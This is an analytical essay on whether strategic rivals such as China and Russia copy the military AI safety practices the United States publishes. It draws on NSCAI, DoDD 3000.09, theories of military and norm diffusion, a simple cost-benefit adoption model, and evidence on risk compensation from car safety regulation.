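# Do Strategic Rivals Copy the AI Safety Practices Their Competitors Publish?

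## Published safety practices and the claim that rivals will copy them

Governments and companies that build dangerous technology often publish their safety rules. A military may announce that people must exercise judgment over what its weapons attack, and an AI company may list the tests a model has to pass before release. Some American officials and analysts argue that foreign competitors read these rules and that some will adopt them. If they are right, publishing is an easy way to make an adversary's weapons less prone to accidents. Whether rivals behave like this is disputed, and the answer depends a good deal on what a government publishes and what counts as copying.

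A strategic rival is a state that plans for possible war or sustained competition with the publishing state. For the United States, this mostly means China and Russia. Allies read the same documents, but they have another reason to follow them, since their forces may have to fight alongside American ones with compatible equipment and rules. Allies are therefore useful for comparison but poor evidence about how rivals behave. A safety practice is a rule, procedure or device for preventing accidents, unauthorized use or loss of control. Doctrine is an official statement of how an armed force or agency intends to act, and it can include safety practices.

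The standard example is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a public directive issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It covers, among other things, weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Its best-known clause is a human-judgment requirement, which says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it a myth that the directive requires a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each engagement.

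Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who served in the Pentagon under the Biden administration, wrote the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy while there, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Rules of Engagement*. The United States launched this set of principles in 2023 and invited other states to endorse it. In remarks that appear in Up & Coming Weekly's *DOD committed to ethical use of artificial intelligence*, Horowitz said the United States hoped that other countries would come to treat the matter "as seriously as the department has". Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, addressed rivals more directly. In Fox News' *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons*, he spoke of a "real opportunity" to establish rules of responsible behavior and said that all major militaries,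 including China's, would have to face this conversation.

### The claim and its advocates

The fullest official version of this claim comes from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress and issued its final report in 2021. The chapter on weapons, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, begins with American self-interest. The United States cannot assume that other countries will test their AI weapons properly, and a badly tested weapon that misfires could start or widen a fight that neither side wanted. The US government therefore has reason to care how carefully the Russian and Chinese armed forces test their AI weapons.

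One of the commission's proposals relies almost entirely on publication to influence rivals. The commission asked the United States to state publicly that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. It argued that this statement would reduce competitors' fear of a sudden AI-enabled strike and "could incentivize other countries to make equivalent pledges". It admitted that nobody could verify these pledges, but thought they might still improve stability, because a country that trusts others not to build risky automated launch systems has less reason to build one itself.

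NSCAI calls this situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so news of a rival's restraint changes nothing. The reasoning instead fits what game theorists call an assurance game. A government that wants an automated launch system only because it fears that its rival is building one loses that motive once it is confident of the rival's restraint, and two restrained governments can both stay restrained. The argument for publishing a pledge therefore requires that the rival be motivated by fear. The commission partly concedes this in a note, saying that leaders might automate a launch because they trust machines more than people to carry out the order, and that a political agreement would probably not address such a motive.

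A second proposal was for research on hardware and software features that would stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming an autonomous weapon. The commission added that the United States could share these methods with Russia and China "if appropriate". Its precedent was the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The commission said the United States shared PALs with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. Jason Matheny, who has called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI", was one of the commissioners and the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, according to CSET's *AI war games and the challenge of China*.

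Despite the slogan, NSCAI said in a note to the chapter that it was unclear whether AI has any equivalent of the PAL, meaning a technology that would reduce the risk of unauthorized or accidental escalation without also making the weapon much more effective in combat. It wanted to judge any sharing case by case. NSCAI's online summary of the chapter keeps the call for research but omits the sentence about Russia and China.

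More recently, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also appealed to PALs and suggested that the United States may again want to make its competitors safer to protect itself. In *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards* (Breaking Defense, November 2025), Jacob Stokes, Paul Scharre and Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked the Trump administration to work with allies on compatible systems, lead on global norms, and talk to China where interests overlap. They argued for norms on the grounds that accidents with military AI benefit nobody, since they can kill civilians, escalate a crisis, or turn the public against the technology. They wrote that Washington "can influence how militaries around the world adopt AI" by sharing good methods for checking that AI weapons perform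 as designed.

The boldest wording is in *Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, a Stanford University policy memo by Naomi Solomon that proposes American rules for military use of large language models. Solomon expects such rules to set a global precedent, "pushing other nations to model their frameworks similarly", because the United States leads in both military power and technology. This claim about prestige needs support separate from the claim about fear, since a government can admire a leading military's equipment and have no interest in its review boards.

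Much of what these advocates recommend has little to do with publication. The NSCAI chapter contains at least three ways of influencing a rival. A public statement about nuclear launch depends on foreign officials reading it and responding. Handing over a method for locking a weapon is direct technical help. An "international autonomous incidents agreement", which the commission wanted to model on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies about incidents at sea, would be a negotiated bargain with concessions from each side. The commission also proposed writing standards jointly with allies only, and holding dialogue with Russia and China. The CNAS paper similarly recommends sharing practices to influence militaries in general, but recommends diplomacy with Beijing. If talks or technical help succeeded, that would tell us little about whether a rival copies what it merely reads.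 Advocates who cite the PAL as a precedent for publishing are using an example that, on the commission's own description, is technical help.

### The opposing expectation

Foreign officials might also see a published rule as propaganda, weakness, or a constraint to exploit. The sources for this view are American too, and often the same people. NSCAI, which had hoped for equivalent nuclear pledges, argued against a treaty banning autonomous weapons partly because it thought commitments from states such as Russia or China "likely would be empty ones". It said a ban would mainly increase pressure on countries that obey international law. The commission was writing about treaties, but the same worry applies to unilateral rules, which bind only the side that takes them seriously.

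The commission expected the competition to push states toward fielding untested systems and toward designs that react faster, which leaves less time for human oversight. A rival who believes that a rule makes American operators stop to think might exploit it by building weapons to win during the pause. The length of the pause depends on the rule. The Pentagon's directive does not require approval for every shot, and the commission thought that requiring approval for each step of an attack would be unrealistic and might drive commanders back to less precise weapons.

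Foreign military planners could also reasonably take restraint as a sign that the technology does not work yet. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that policies of restraint often stem from unresolved technical limits, including vulnerability to hacking and unexpected behavior in new surroundings. A rival that saw the rule as a temporary fix for an immature weapon, and had more confidence in its own engineers, would see no reason to adopt it.

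Advocates have given rivals grounds to suspect propaganda. NSCAI recommended "a strong international pressure campaign" to condemn Russia and China if they refused to promise human control of nuclear launch. The CNAS authors in Breaking Defense presented standard-setting as part of a contest with China and a source of advantage that Washington could use to pressure Beijing. A Chinese official who reads these passages has fair reason to think that the United States gains whether China signs or refuses, so signing may look like a loss. Pressure and shame sometimes move governments, but they affect what a government is willing to say in public, which is very different from how it tests its weapons.

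These are American predictions about foreign officials, and they are no more authoritative about how those officials reason than the hopeful prediction is. The two predictions are also partly compatible. A defense ministry could denounce an American document as hypocritical and still adopt its testing schedule, because a drone that crashes or attacks its own side endangers that ministry's soldiers first.

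### Principles, procedures and technical detail

How much a rival could copy depends on how much a government has written down. A principle states an aim but leaves open how to reach it. The Political Declaration is a set of principles. The University of Pennsylvania reported that about 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024, but China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had not. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles are another example. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A rival could easily endorse all five principles, but Solomon objects that nobody has turned them into enforceable requirements for testing, monitoring and record-keeping.

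A procedure specifies who must do what, and when. The Pentagon's directive, for example, requires senior officials to approve certain weapons before development begins and again before fielding. A procedure can be as specific as Solomon's own proposal, under which an officer of at least the rank of lieutenant colonel (or a civilian equivalent) would have to approve a language model's output when it contributes to planning in a crisis, and a log would record the prompt, the output and a short justification. Procedures often include a testing regime, the set of evaluations that a system must pass before or during use. A rival that copies a procedure has to staff the reviews and run the tests, which takes more than signing a document.

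The directive sets out a detailed procedure, but nobody has formally defined its central principle, "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations defended this vagueness in 2016 because the right level of judgment changes with the environment. The article describes a similar ambiguity in the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which is one that engages only targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. If a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the formation scatters before the swarm arrives, the definition doesn't settle whether the drones may pursue the tanks individually. A foreign staff that copied the directive word for word would copy these ambiguities too. It might also copy an outdated version, since in 2026 the White House ordered the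 Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

Technical detail means the designs, code, test data and evaluation methods an engineer needs to build or check a safeguard. It could help a rival most, but governments also have the strongest reasons to withhold it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* describes two of the dangers of sharing it. First, some safety techniques also improve performance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, makes the model both better behaved and more capable. Second, tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons involve information that a government would not want leaked. RAND concludes that it may be safer with China to avoid technical matters and stick to topics such as risk-management protocols and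 incident reporting. This protects American secrets, but a Chinese laboratory that accepted an American protocol in full would still have to work out for itself how to make its system safe.

### What counts as copying

Emulation means adopting a practice because another actor has it, so similarity alone does not establish emulation. Two armies may each require live testing because their own weapons have failed, without either having read anything the other wrote.

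A rival can adopt a safety practice on paper, by including it in official texts or statements, or in practice, by changing its equipment, training, testing or operations. Either can happen without the other, and adoption in practice is hard to see from outside. Just Security describes the Altius drones of the American company Anduril, which by some measures could carry out a whole mission by themselves. But an operator makes the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. A foreign analyst who examined only the drone's capabilities could easily miss this restraint, because it lies partly in the operating procedure.

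NSCAI thought this difficulty was general. It judged that states have no feasible technical way to show one another whether a given weapon is autonomous unless they let foreign inspectors read the code, which they are unlikely to do. The same problem affects its 2021 remark that Russia and China had published nothing equivalent to the Pentagon's directive, because that remark covers only published documents. The commission added that both countries likely lacked equivalent procedures in practice too, but it also described those procedures as secret, "if they exist at all".

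## Why states copy one another's militaries, and what this predicts for safety

Armies have long copied one another, and political scientists and sociologists have several competing explanations of why. They developed these theories to explain why a government adopts another country's conscription system or general staff, or joins a ban on land mines, so any predictions about AI testing rules have to be derived from them. This is worth doing because the theories disagree about which practices should spread, so historical cases can support some theories and count against others.

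### Four ways one government influences another

Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in the *Introduction* to a collection on the spread of free markets and democracy, distinguished four mechanisms by which policies spread between countries. Coercion means that a powerful state, or an institution it influences, changes what a weaker government stands to gain or lose, as when the International Monetary Fund attaches conditions to a loan. Competition means that one government's choice makes another's existing policy less advantageous, without anyone applying pressure. For example, if a neighbor cuts taxes on foreign investors, a country that keeps its own taxes high may lose factories. Learning means that a government changes its beliefs about what works because of another country's results. In the fourth, which they call emulation, governments adopt a policy because it has become accepted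 or because their peers have it, without being able to tell whether it works.

Emulation in the broader sense can have any motive. A government may copy another to compete, because it has learned something, or because it wants acceptance. Copying to gain acceptance is more clearly called "copying for legitimacy." Coercion isn't emulation, because a state pressured to adopt a rule might give in even if the state applying the pressure ignored the rule itself.

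Each mechanism should produce a different pattern of adoption. If governments are coerced, the adopters should be those that depend most on whoever is pressing them. If they are competing, they should follow their direct competitors, who need not be the most powerful states. Where governments learn from others, adoption should rise after a visible success, and where they want legitimacy, it should spread among countries with shared culture and professional ties. Simmons and colleagues concede that the mechanisms are not always easy to distinguish. A government that learns only from countries it already resembles looks much like one that simply imitates them.

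Safety practices fit some of these mechanisms badly. The United States has little leverage over how Russian or Chinese forces test their weapons. On this account, competition spreads a policy when governments can see its effects within a few years, but a safeguard against a rare accident may show no effect for decades. Learning has a similar problem, because rivals cannot observe an accident that a safeguard prevented. They can sometimes observe one when a safeguard fails, so they may learn more from the publishing state's accidents than from its rules.

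Governments also learn selectively. In the same collection, Chang Kil Lee and David Strang studied rich countries that cut public employment in the 1980s and 1990s. Those governments responded to evidence that cuts helped the economy and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors helped it. A defense ministry that already believes safeguards slow weapons down could likewise discount foreign test results that contradict that belief.

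### Copying the army that wins

The best-known theory of military copying comes from Kenneth Waltz, who argued in 1979 that states cannot safely fall behind because no world government protects them. *The Security Imaginary* (Pretorius, 2008) sets out the steps. A government sees a threat and looks for the most effective military methods available, which Waltz described as those "contrived by the country of greatest capability and ingenuity". It then adopts them unless it lacks the information or resources to do so.

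Waltz expected a frightened state to match its rival's strength. NSCAI also based its hope for matching nuclear pledges on fear, but it expected a frightened rival to match restraint once that rival felt safer.

The political scientist João Resende-Santos applied this theory to Argentina, Brazil and Chile, which rebuilt their armies on European models in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009) reprints part of Andrew Kirkendall's review of his book. Kirkendall accepted that Prussia's victory over the much-admired French army in 1870–71 made the South Americans want to copy the Prussians. They had already adopted British naval practices, so they were copying the leader in each branch rather than following a single patron.

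Kirkendall thought the book's main achievement was to show how much each of the three governments was reacting to threats it perceived from the other two. The governments were therefore not copying the countries they feared. Chile, for example, had no reason to worry about a German invasion. It adopted Germany's methods to use against its neighbors, which then had to respond.

In 1885, Chile hired Emil Körner, a German captain, to train its officers. Resende-Santos (2009), in *Military Emulation in Chile, 1885–1914*, treats that year as the start of three decades of copying. Argentina kept its old army for about another decade. In 1896 its war minister, Guillermo Villanueva, warned that it was "no longer possible to improvise armies as in the past", and two years later the journalist Ernesto Quesada complained about the country's military "negligence" in the face of Chile. According to Resende-Santos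 (2009), in *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930*, lack of money did not cause the delay. The delay is hard to explain with a simple version of Waltz's theory, because Argentina had both a rival across the Andes and the means to respond.

The European models covered almost every part of running an army, including conscription and training, the recruitment and schooling of officers, the general staff, the chain of command, and the organization of reserves. South American governments hired German and French missions to direct the work in person instead of relying on manuals alone. The missions could pass on tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and which no document contains. The case is good evidence that governments copy winners but weak evidence that publication is enough, since the copying relied on direct technical help.

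Even with this help, the copies were incomplete. *O Exército Brasileiro e a emulação dos modelos francês e estadunidense* (2016), an article in a Brazilian naval journal about the army's use of French and American models, defines emulation as deliberate imitation that produces a hybrid. Brazil adopted conscription on paper years before it did so in practice, passing a law for a draft lottery in 1908 but not holding the first lottery until 1916.

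The new armies did not bring reliable civilian control either. Civilian governments introduced the changes because they wanted the system that beat France, but Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Militaries* (2009) quotes Kirkendall's remark that the long-term result was weaker civilian authority over the military. Across South America, stronger and more professional armies were associated with fewer revolts by outsiders, but not with fewer revolts from inside the state, such as coups.

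France itself is a closer match to the present question, because it copied the enemy it most feared. It began copying the German army, without an invitation, because it had lost a war to Germany.

Pretorius objects that theories of this kind treat threats as objective facts that any government would recognize. She argues that societies construct their sense of danger from their culture, and that the military models they import then change it. A defender of competitive copying can reply that the theory needs only perceived threats, which Resende-Santos documented. The reply works if there is independent evidence of what a government feared. Otherwise, the perceived threat would have to be inferred from whether the government copied, and no failure to copy, including Argentina's lost decade, could count against the theory.

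The competitive theory predicts that a rival will copy a safety practice that seems to help the leading military win. Examples include testing that stops drones from attacking their own side and a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon under the leadership's command, but not a rule that protects foreign civilians and slows operations. Rivals should copy these practices after wars rather than after the practices are published. If an army with loosely supervised autonomous weapons wins the next major war, the theory also predicts that other armies will copy the loose supervision.

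### Money and the ability to reorganize

Argentina's delay suggests that wanting to copy and being able to pay are not always enough. Michael Horowitz, who later worked on the Political Declaration as a Pentagon official, offered an explanation for such cases in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. He argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on financial intensity, which is how much money adoption takes, and organizational capital, which is an armed force's ability to change how it recruits, trains and fights. Adoption capacity is the money and organizational ability that a state needs to take up an innovation.

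Copying is only one possible response to a rival's innovation. *The Diffusion of Military Power*, an article about the book of that name in the Emirati military magazine Al Jundi, lists others: a government can counter the innovation, look for allies or move toward neutrality. A state that cannot afford aircraft carriers might buy submarines to sink them. Fewer states can adopt an innovation if it is expensive, and even rich states may fail if it requires an armed force to break up its existing career paths and habits.

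Pretorius gives an example of how much organizational change copying can require. After the Gulf War of 1990–91, many armed forces wanted to adopt the American model of high-technology warfare, which depends on decentralized command. Singapore could afford the equipment, but a young Singaporean officer wrote in 1992 that his colleagues put too much weight on "face" and hierarchy, so constructive criticism from below was extremely rare, and that dispelling subordinates' fear of speaking up would take much time and effort. Many safety practices also depend on subordinates being willing to speak up. An incident-reporting system, for example, is useless if technicians expect to suffer for reporting software faults.

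Adoption capacity theory therefore predicts that rivals will adopt safety devices before they adopt reviewers with a veto, largely regardless of price. A coded lock costs money, but an armed force can add it to a weapon without changing anyone's authority. An independent test office that can stop a weapons program costs little by military standards, but it takes authority away from the people who run the program. The prediction is less clear for a rule that requires human judgment. A staff officer can write the rule into a manual in an afternoon, but operators need training, time and information before it changes anything.

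The theory's critics have concentrated on measurement. When Horowitz used the theory to explain which terrorist groups took up suicide bombing, he treated an organization's age as a sign of how rigid it was. In an H-Diplo/ISSF exchange, two critics argued that age does not fit the management research the theory draws on, and that size would be a better measure. The objection weakens the test on terrorist groups more than the reasoning about states, but it still matters for prediction. If scholars cannot agree on how to measure flexibility, they can easily conclude after the fact that any army that failed to copy was rigid.

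### Copying for legitimacy

Both Waltz and Horowitz assumed that governments copy because they expect to fight better. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organizations often become similar for reasons unrelated to performance. Talking About Organizations' *Institutional Isomorphism* explains their distinction between competitive isomorphism, in which organizations become similar because only some designs survive, and institutional isomorphism, which happens whether or not the shared design works better.

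In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture on the article's history, Powell (2023) restated that where competition is fierce and poor performers fail, competition explains why organizations are similar. Where competition is less fierce, organizations in the same field may still converge under three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from common regulators or from others' informal demands. Mimetic pressure arises when success is ambiguous or unpredictable, which makes imitating a respected organization safer than defending one's own choice. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same standards and take them from job to job.

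Armies in peacetime fit this description well, because years can pass before a war shows which of them had the right design. Theo Farrell found an example in the Irish army of 1921–1941. Ireland had won its independence through guerrilla warfare and had little money for defense. Its officers nevertheless followed the accepted idea of what a professional army should look like. They modeled theirs on the British army and planned to meet an invasion in conventional battle, which Farrell called suicidal.

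Safety practices are especially open to this kind of copying because nobody can easily see whether they work. A ministry that wants to look responsible can publish AI principles, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether it does any testing. According to the theory, states usually adopt such practices widely on paper but weakly in practice. Simmons and colleagues describe research by David Strang and Patricia Chang on International Labor Organization treaties about welfare rights. Many countries ratified the treaties, but welfare spending rose afterward only in developed countries.

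Poverty explains much of that gap, but it would not explain the same gap in China. Human rights treaties are a better parallel. Simmons and colleagues report that even governments that Amnesty International criticizes for abuses sign them to show commitment to global norms. More money would not make these governments comply, because they lack the will to.

Normative pressure could have a deeper effect. If Chinese and American test engineers learned the same methods and regarded skipping a test as bad engineering, they might bring safety practices into weapons testing without any announcement. Secrecy limits this, since weapons engineers in rival countries seldom train or work together. Civilian engineers have more contact, and some of them later work on military systems.

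DiMaggio and Powell's theory has been criticized for making the world look more uniform than it is. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, argues that its influence produced a one-sided picture of how institutions develop. He also partly defends the original article, noting that it offered a different explanation of similarity and never claimed that similarity was more common than difference. Powell now also asks what happens when the pressures conflict. A Chinese officer may feel professional pressure to test a weapon more thoroughly and political pressure to field it by a fixed date. The theory describes what copying for legitimacy looks like but gives little help in predicting which pressure will prevail.

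### The life cycle of a norm

A norm is a shared standard of proper conduct, and norm diffusion is its spread from some states to others. In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described this spread as a life cycle with three stages. In the first stage, emergence, committed individuals and organizations persuade a few governments to adopt a new standard. When enough governments have adopted it, the norm reaches a tipping point and the second stage, the cascade, begins. Other governments then follow quickly, often without any demand from their own citizens, because they want to belong, to be respected abroad and to look legitimate at home. In the final stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

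Finnemore and Sikkink's main example is women's suffrage. American campaigners met at Seneca Falls in 1848, and by 1930 twenty states had given women the vote. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink concluded that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted it. The campaign against anti-personnel land mines fits this pattern. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

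The Political Declaration on military AI has roughly 58 endorsements, which is close to this threshold, since a third of the United Nations' 193 members is 64. But this number overstates the breadth of its support, because many of the signers are American allies. Finnemore and Sikkink also thought that some states are critical, meaning that their absence compromises the norm's purpose, as the absence of countries that made land mines would have compromised the ban. China and Russia are clearly critical to a norm against careless military AI, and neither has endorsed the declaration.

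The land mine treaty spread without the United States, so a norm can cascade even when a great power stays out. This precedent is less reassuring for military AI. A mine ban protects farmers in every country that observes it, even if the United States does not, but a rule meant to prevent an accidental war between the United States and China does little to prevent one if 150 other countries adopt it and China does not.

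The suffrage case also weakens the idea that other countries will follow American rules because America leads. New Zealand, Australia and Finland gave women the vote first, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later. Finnemore and Sikkink did think that norms spread more easily from countries that others regard as successful, but that success need not be military, and a rival may admire only the publishing state's weapons.

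This theory usefully distinguishes between whether a norm exists and whether states obey it. When the United States explained why it still needed land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognized a norm against them, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. By the same reasoning, a rival that begins to justify a weapon that operates without human supervision has started to accept that such a weapon needs justifying. This suggests that a norm is influencing the rival, but not yet that the weapon is safer.

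The theory describes cascades much better than it forecasts them. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledged that nobody had explained why tipping happens or how to predict where it will, and they offered the one-third figure tentatively. They also said that many norms never reach the threshold. So a declaration that stalls at 58 endorsements does not refute the theory, and one that passes 64 with no acceleration would only weaken it.

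### How recipients rewrite imported norms

In the life cycle, persuasion mostly runs from campaigners to the governments they want to convert. Acharya, in *How Ideas Spread* (2004), objected that this makes the receiving side too passive. He argued that scholars had concentrated on good global norms that defeat bad local ones, and had paid too little attention to localization, in which local actors rework a foreign norm until it fits what they already believe and do.

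People usually resist an outside norm at first because they doubt that it is useful and fear that it will undermine their own institutions. Some respected insiders then conclude that it could strengthen those institutions, and they present it in familiar terms. They attach it to an existing local norm and drop the parts that do not fit. If this succeeds, it leads to new policies or organizations that still clearly show the local influence. It is likely to fail if the advocates look like agents of a foreign power, or if the norm threatens something central to the group's identity.

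Acharya tested the idea on two proposals to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in the 1990s. The first drew on a European idea of common security and called for regular security talks among all the region's powers. ASEAN reworked it and built a new regional security institution around its own habits of consultation. The second would have let members comment on and respond to one another's internal problems. It conflicted with ASEAN's rule against interfering in members' internal affairs and produced only some weak policy instruments.

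Acharya's most relevant example is the Soviet Union, a strategic rival of the United States. During the Cold War, Western thinkers proposed non-provocative defense, which means arranging armed forces so that they can repel an invasion but are poorly suited to launching one. Geoffrey Wiseman's research, which Acharya cites, shows how supporters inside the Soviet defense community promoted the idea by reviving a "defensive" tradition from Soviet history, partly to reassure critics at home that they weren't simply borrowing from the West.

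This suggests that a rival has good reason to hide its sources. A Chinese or Russian officer who wants stricter testing will probably have more success quoting a national hero than quoting the Pentagon. If nobody cites an American document, that is therefore only weak evidence that nobody read it, and a search of Chinese military writers' citations could miss some of the most successful borrowing.

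Localization also predicts which parts of a copied practice will survive. Armed forces in one-party states already insist on tight political control from the top, so a rule that keeps people in charge of nuclear launch fits their existing practice. Letting an inspector overrule a senior commander, or publishing reports on failed tests, fits much less well. The rival might keep the phrase "human control" but use it to mean control by the party leadership, whereas the American text meant judgment by a commander in the field.

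Almost any outcome short of outright rejection could count as localization, including a slogan that changes nothing. To address this, Acharya looks for institutional change. For ASEAN, he counted new tasks, members, procedures and organizations. For a safety practice, the equivalents would be a new testing unit, a budget for it, or a new step that a weapons program must pass.

### Predictions for safety practices

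The table shows what each theory implies when one state publishes a safety practice and a strategic rival reads it. These implications are inferences from theories about other subjects. Several can be true at once, because a rival may copy one practice to win and another to look respectable.

| Theory | What prompts the rival | On paper | In practice | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
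| Coercion | Pressure from a state it depends on | The text that the stronger state demands | Only what the stronger state can check | Adoption by a rival under no pressure |
| Competition | A threat, and a war in which the practice seemed to help | No particular need for a public text | Safeguards that improve reliability or command | Real adoption of a safeguard that costs combat power |
| Learning | Visible results, above all accidents | Rules revised after the event | Fixes for the failure it saw | Adoption with no results to learn from |
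| Adoption capacity | Some other motive, plus money and the ability to reorganize | Easy, since texts demand little | Add-on devices early, independent reviewers late or never | A rigid armed force quickly accepting reviewers with a veto |
| Copying for legitimacy | Uncertainty about what works, an audience, or shared professional standards | Wide adoption in similar words | Weak, unless professionals carry the practice with them | Secret adoption that no audience can see |
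| Norm life cycle | Endorsement by about a third of states, including critical ones | Slow at first, then sudden | Late, once people take the norm for granted | No acceleration after the threshold |
| Localization | Respected insiders who can fit the practice to local tradition | Rewritten in domestic terms, with no foreign source named | The parts that strengthen existing institutions | Wholesale adoption of a rule that weakens a strong institution |

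Some safeguards are weak tests of which theory is right. A lock that prevents unauthorized nuclear launch strengthens central command, needs little reorganization and makes its owner look responsible, so nearly every theory in the table predicts that a rival will want one. A rule that makes weapons slower or gives outsiders a veto is a harder test. If a rival accepted the disadvantages of such a rule and enforced it without publicizing it, that would be strong evidence against both the competitive theory and the view that rivals adopt safety rules mainly for show.

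## When copying a safety practice pays

A rival will adopt a safeguard that slows its weapon only if it expects the added safety to outweigh the lost speed. The model below uses invented numbers to show when publishing the safeguard can change that decision.

### A simple adoption model

Suppose a safety practice lowers the probability of a serious accident by *d*, and an accident would cost the rival *L*. The expected benefit is *d* times *L*. The practice costs *c* in money and performance, and *s* in lost competitive speed, for example because a weapon reaches the field a year later. Learning how to do it costs *k*, which covers research, failed attempts and training. A rival that weighs only its own gains and losses adopts the practice if

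*dL* > *c* + *s* + *k*

In this model, publication lowers only *k*, by sparing readers the work of repeating the publisher's research. The saving could be large for AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory AI safety research has high upfront costs and produces knowledge that spills over easily to others. But *k* rarely falls to zero, since readers still lack the publisher's tacit knowledge.

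Let *d* be 0.05 and *L* be 1,000, so the benefit is 50. Learning the practice costs 40 without the publication and 5 with it.

| *c* + *s* | Total cost without publication | Total cost with publication | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 10 | Adopts either way |
| 30 | 70 | 35 | Adopts only if the practice is published |
| 60 | 100 | 65 | Refuses either way |

Publication changes the decision only when *c* + *s* is at least 10 and less than 45. Below 10, the rival would have worked out the practice for itself. It may still read and even cite the published version, but publication only saves it money. Above 50, the rival would refuse to adopt the practice even if learning it were free.

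Practices that are hard to invent but easy to use, such as a good method for finding software faults, are the most likely to fall in the middle band. Publishing technical detail lowers *k* far more than publishing a principle does.

Real publications can also affect the other terms. Convincing test results might persuade a rival that *d* is larger than it thought. A credible promise of restraint, such as NSCAI's proposed nuclear pledge, might lower *s* for a rival that is hurrying out of fear. Copying a practice can also bring legitimacy, a benefit that *dL* omits, though a rival may be able to get it by adopting the practice only on paper.

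### Harm that falls on others

*L* includes only what the rival would lose. Suppose an accident does 1,000 in damage, 600 of it to foreigners whom the rival's government does not care about. *L* is then 400, and the rival's benefit from copying is 20. If *c* + *s* is 30, the rival will not copy the practice even if learning is free, although copying would prevent 50 in expected harm at a total cost of 35.

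When deciding whether to copy a safety practice, a rival counts foreigners' losses only if they also hurt the rival, for example through retaliation, demands for compensation or lost trade. Publishing a practice is therefore more promising when the danger also threatens the rival. An accidental war with the United States would be a disaster for China too, so China has its own reasons to prevent one. A rival has less reason to adopt safeguards that mainly protect civilians in a third country.

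A rival may have little reason to copy a safety practice, even to prevent a disaster that would ruin it, if it expects somebody else to cause the disaster anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all race in which the same catastrophic loss appears in every player's payoff. The loss cancels out of the choice between waiting and deploying, so a larger loss does not make anyone more cautious. In the adoption inequality, *L* is enormous but *d* is close to zero, because one player's care hardly changes the chance of disaster.

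### Risk compensation

Adopting a safeguard does not guarantee fewer accidents, because users may take more risk once each risky act is safer. This is called risk compensation. Suppose an armed force flies 100 autonomous missions a year, each with a 2 percent chance of a serious accident, so it expects two accidents a year. A new safeguard halves the risk per mission to 1 percent, so expected accidents fall only if the force flies fewer than 200 missions a year. If commanders respond by flying 250, they should expect 2.5 accidents, 25 percent more than before.

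Risk compensation makes a rival more likely to adopt a safety practice, because the rival gains extra missions as well as safety, but it reduces the benefit to the state that published the practice. Fears that PALs would encourage riskier nuclear postures follow the same logic. For AI, *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that training on human feedback may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, models than they otherwise would have.

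The best-known evidence comes from car safety regulation, which the United States began in the 1960s. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) found evidence consistent with drivers taking more risks after the rules took effect. Its most controversial conclusion was that extra deaths among people outside the cars offset the lives saved inside them. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) pointed to other studies in which seat belts and federal design standards had substantially reduced occupants' deaths. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) later found some offsetting behavior, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it.

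A later study supported Peltzman more strongly. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, of whom about 270 switched to a car with airbags and about 270 to one with antilock brakes. Earlier work had mostly used state or national totals, which can make a device look more effective than it is if careful drivers are more likely to buy it. Careful drivers in this sample were more likely to buy both devices. After adjusting for this, the researchers found no significant effect of either device on collisions or injuries, and inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. However, they did not observe speeds, and their sample included only 16 accidents with evident injury or worse, so they could easily have missed a reduction in serious injuries.

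Peltzman later called his own study "primitive" in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, and said that his critics dispute the size of the offset rather than its existence. But Winston and colleagues cite two researchers who thought the evidence had repeatedly refuted the hypothesis. On balance, the car studies make a partial offset plausible and a complete one doubtful.

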